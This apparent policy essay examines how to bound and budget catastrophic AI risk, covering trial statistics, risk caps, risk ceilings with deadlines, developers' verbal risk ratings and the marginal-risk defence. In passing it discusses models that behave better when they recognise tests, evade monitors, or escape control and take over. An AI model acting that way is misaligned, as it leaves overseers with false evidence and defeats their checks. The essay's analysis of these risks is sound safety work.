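Suppose a developer runs n independent trials of a model and none of them ends in failure. If each trial has a probability p of failing, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians often take as an upper bound the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

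(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 100 clean trials, this 95% upper bound is about 3%. The developer needs about 30,000 clean trials to lower it to 1 in 10,000, and about 3 million to lower it to 1 in a million. If one trial fails, reaching 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. No finite number of trials brings the bound to zero.

Developers cannot test for extinction directly, so they test for lesser failures, such as deceiving a user or breaking out of a test environment, and infer the larger risk from those. The inference holds only if models behave in tests as they do in use. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic found signs of test awareness shaping Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic gave little indication of how this changed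 the model's behaviour. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, 30,000 trials without a failure could provide very little evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.

Testers also have to notice the failures. Anthropic's first search of its records covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a break-in from January 2026 (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

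A huge number of trials doesn't help much either if each one is tiny. By the 3/n rule, 481 million transcripts without a catastrophe would put the upper bound on the risk at about 1 in 160 million per transcript. If the risk were that high, a billion transcripts would still include about six catastrophes on average.

Developers can try to reach a low figure by combining safeguards. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a model attempts something terrible and the monitoring misses it. About 300 trials of each without a failure would put both probabilities below 1%, and multiplying them gives a figure below 1 in 10,000. But this works only if the two failures are independent. A model that recognises tests might behave well in the first set of trials and also be able to evade the monitors, so one hidden ability could defeat both safeguards.

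### Zero as a burden of proof

Defenders of a zero standard can accept all of this, because their standard doesn't require anyone to measure a risk of zero. Taleb and his co-authors treat it as a burden of proof on whoever proposes the risk. Others refuse to proceed at all. Yampolskiy, for example, calls for a permanent ban, which more testing would not lift. A ban is also easier to enforce than a numerical risk limit, since an inspector can find out whether a company trained a new model, but not whether the model's risk was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100.

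Defenders also fear that any limit above zero would be raised over time. The people who estimate a model's risk often work for the company that wants to release it, and nobody can test an estimate of 1 in 10,000 by waiting to see whether the disaster happens. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model just over the limit has a strong financial incentive to argue for raising the limit slightly.

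Companies have already loosened some of their safety promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) reviews 12 companies' plans for managing catastrophic risks. Between February and August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Anthropic later removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length.

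These examples count against vague promises at least as much as against numerical ones. A change from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is easier to notice than a change from "would" to "may". Stelling and colleagues favour explicit risk tolerances partly because any weakening of them is visible.

Anyone who proposes a burden of proof also has to specify what would satisfy it. If "near-certainty" means a risk below 1 in 10,000, the standard is effectively a numerical limit and has the same testing problems. If no evidence could ever be enough, the standard is a ban. A ban may be the right policy for a system that nobody knows how to control, but its supporters have to defend it as a ban and consider its drawbacks, including the danger from developers who ignore it.

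### A monthly cap for each company

In August 2026, a detailed proposal for a numerical limit appeared in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. The group describes four ways for the US government to slow dangerous development:

- order a temporary pause, which would be the simplest to enforce;
- require companies to spend minimum shares of their computing power on serving customers (for example 70%) and on safety research that they publish (for example 25%);
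- let companies use only older models for AI research, perhaps ones that finished training at least nine months earlier;
- cap the existential risk that each company may create, for example at 1% a month.

The AI Futures Project thinks the cap would be the best option if the government could carry it out well. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk a company's operations will create over a coming period, and the government would take a weighted average of their estimates. The assessors would have to estimate the risk beforehand, because measuring the damage afterwards is useless when one failure is irreversible.

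A cap on risk rewards companies for being safer as well as for being slower. A company could stay under it by choosing a safer algorithm that needs ten times as much computing power, or by withdrawing a model it caught misbehaving. The cap also covers models a company uses only internally, and a company gains nothing by splitting one release into several.

The group reached the 1% by working backwards from a total. In its example, the 18 months it takes at full speed to get from automated coding to AI that surpasses top human experts carry a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Regulation might lower that to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, 18 months contain 54 company-months, and

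1 − 0.99^54 = 41.9%,

so the figures roughly agree. A total of exactly 40% would allow 0.94% per company per month, compared with about 2.5% at full speed.

The result depends on development taking 18 months, as it would without regulation, but a cap is meant to slow development. If three companies took 30 months at 1% a month each, the chance of takeover would be 60%, and holding it to 40% would require a cap of 0.57% a month each. More companies would also raise the chance, to 64% for six companies at 0.94% a month each over 18 months.

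The 1% is also an average. Since the early months would probably be less dangerous than the later ones, the group would set the maximum for any one month above that average. Companies that used the maximum every month would then exceed the intended total, so the government would need to limit the total as well.

The AI Futures Project calls its own threshold "enormously high" in one sense. It notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a 1 in 1 billion chance of catastrophic failure per aircraft flight-hour. A risk of 1% a month is about 1 in 73,000 an hour, roughly 14,000 times as high. An AI takeover would also be far worse than a plane crash, because it would permanently disempower humanity and possibly cause extinction. Investigators can study a crash to make later aircraft safer, but a permanent takeover would leave no such chance.

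The group nevertheless warns that companies might find even 1% extremely hard to achieve, because AI would be improving so fast. It chose 40% as what the United States might manage on its own while competing with China. This is set up as a risk budget, but the total reflects what seems feasible, and hardly anyone would call a 40% chance of losing control acceptable. Someone persuaded by the ruin argument would see the figures as a reason to change the conditions that make 40% look like the best available result. The group wants an international agreement, which it thinks could gain years or even decades instead of about one year.

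It also lists several weaknesses in the proposal. The government would depend on assessors who can produce accurate numbers, but existing outside assessments do not estimate risk numerically. Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe. A hostile government could inflate the estimate for a company it disliked, and this would be hard to prove because the estimate is a matter of judgement. A cap on near-term risk may give companies too little reason to fund research that is useful only later.

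### A risk ceiling with a deadline

A limit on risk is of little use if developers cannot meet it in the time they have. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a government could promise both to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than a year. The delay is capped at a year because the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need that long to catch up if the leading country stopped.

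In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The hazard rate at any moment is

(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75% and the 40% from the AI Futures Project, and works out from them how productive safety research would have to be. At that productivity, a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

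The ceiling is a combined hazard rate of 0.0492 a month for three companies, or about 1.6% a month each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard almost six times. That takes at least 17.2 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. The company has 30 months, made up of 18 months at full speed and 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, 30 months are not enough, and no policy can meet the ceiling within the permitted delay.

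Gan then gives a policy that works when productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. The company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research, then follows the original development path a year late. Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so research that would have needed half of the company's chips needs only an eighth a year later, which leaves the rest for safety research. Gan doesn't establish whether any policy would succeed when productivity is between 57% and 69%.

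At 69% productivity, this policy lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and receive no service for the first 30 months. If the government could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, it could keep both promises with only seven and a half months of initial safety work. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the risk would also be 8%. Better evidence about how well safety research works would therefore let the government promise a strict ceiling with a much smaller loss of services.

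Rules that fix how companies divide their computing power make the date of each advance predictable, but they don't make the risk predictable. If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares of computing power that Gan tests would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because slower development would leave companies operating dangerous models for longer.

A monthly ceiling guarantees surprisingly little about the total. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the cumulative risk would be

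1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30) = 77.2%,

slightly more than the 75% at full speed. The 8% comes from the safety policy, which keeps the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the total directly. But a strict budget would be hard to meet. Spreading a total of 1% evenly over 30 months would require a ceiling about 150 times lower, and by Gan's formula at least 38 months of safety research, so it would break the deadline.

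The results depend on the generous assumptions that the company obeys the rules, assessors can measure the hazard, the danger ends when the final model arrives, and safety knowledge from early models keeps its full value for later ones. If half of that value is lost, the policy succeeds only if safety research is more productive than assumed. The starting risk matters less. The productivity thresholds did not change when Gan reran the scenario with a 25%, 10% or 5% chance of catastrophe at full speed and lowered the ceiling in proportion.

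### How developers describe the remaining risk

Developers mostly describe their tolerance for catastrophic risk in words. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the 12 companies they assessed expressed it as a probability of harm of a given severity, and they scored every company below 25% on defining a tolerance. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't say what chance of such harm it would accept. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may be more careful in practice.

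Anthropic publishes unusually detailed ratings of the risk of sabotage by its models. In February 2026, it called this risk "very low but not negligible". In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview kept "very low" but added that the risk was higher than for previous models. In June, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated that model much the same way, compared with earlier Sonnet models. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared the model with Fable 5, whose risk Anthropic had rated "very low", and reported no new concerning alignment properties.

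Anthropic changed its rating in the September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describing the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low" because of what it had learned from the security incidents. Anthropic released both models and gave the same rating three weeks later in the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

Ratings such as "low" are too vague to add up. A hundred independent releases carry a total risk of 0.1% if "low" means 1 in 100,000, but 9.5% if it means 1 in 1,000. Even Anthropic has confused its two lowest ratings. In June, it corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which had used "low" where the detailed section used "very low". Two months later, the same difference in wording reflected a real change in its assessment.

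The vagueness grows when an argument combines several verbal judgements. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely", and says that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it exists. If these phrases mean 1% and 60%, the remaining risk is up to 0.4%. If they mean 0.1% and 80%, it is up to 0.02%, which is 20 times lower. Over 100 independent releases, the cumulative risk would be up to 33% in the first case and 2% in the second.

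METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. A later review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had less information to draw on. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic requested no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but a numerical cap would require far more access than they had.

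No developer is known to publish a running total of the risk from its releases. Anthropic's risk reports come closest, because they cover several models at once, including some the company has not released. But each report rates only the models of one period, and gives no numbers that could be combined into a total for the series.

A running total would also need corrections. The August report disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for contractors from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that had counted on those filters when it estimated its risk would have to raise that estimate, leaving less of its risk budget for new models even though the earlier ones had caused no catastrophe.

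### The marginal-risk defence

Many developers would reject a total that includes their rivals' risks and count only the risk that their own release adds. If another company is about to release an equally dangerous model, they argue, one more makes little difference. Stelling and colleagues found such clauses in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. In the version they assessed, Anthropic wrote that if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards, "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be ..." and Anthropic might lower its own requirements.

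This defence has some merit, because a careful company that holds back alone loses customers and influence, and the public may end up using a less careful company's model instead. If the company's restraint would not lower the total risk, it is unclear whom that restraint protects.

The defence is most convincing for misuse. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models, and there is a 1% chance that somebody will use one of them to cause a catastrophe. If one company withdrew its model, an attacker could use another, so each company can truthfully say that its model adds almost no risk. The total risk is still 1%, and the companies could remove it if all three withdrew their models, but the defence gives none of them a reason to do so.

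It is much weaker when the danger comes from the model itself. If each of three models has an independent 1% chance of escaping control and causing extinction, releasing the third raises the total risk from 1.99% to 2.97%, almost as large an increase as if it were the only model. The increase would be smaller if all three shared a flaw, but to rely on this, a company would need evidence that its model could fail only in the same way as the others.

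Critics reply that marginal reasoning lets total risk grow without limit, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule allows each new model to be up to 10% riskier than the riskiest one on the market. If every release uses the full allowance, the permitted risk per model after 25 releases is almost 11 times the starting level. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies which measure their risk against competitors could collectively weaken their standards in this way.

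A company can drift in the same way by comparing each model only with its own previous one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the misalignment risk from Mythos 5.2 remains low. But he complains that Anthropic gathers data on each slightly more capable model and then decides by feel whether it has crossed a threshold. He wants to know in advance what result would count as crossing one.

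The AI Futures Project applies similar reasoning to countries. It suggests that the United States could relax its cap on risk if China accelerated, and tighten it if China adopted similar rules. Americans would then accept more risk just when the risk from China was rising, though that may be sensible for a government that fears losing the race more than it fears its own companies' models. Under a shared budget, by contrast, faster Chinese development would leave less of the allowance for American companies.
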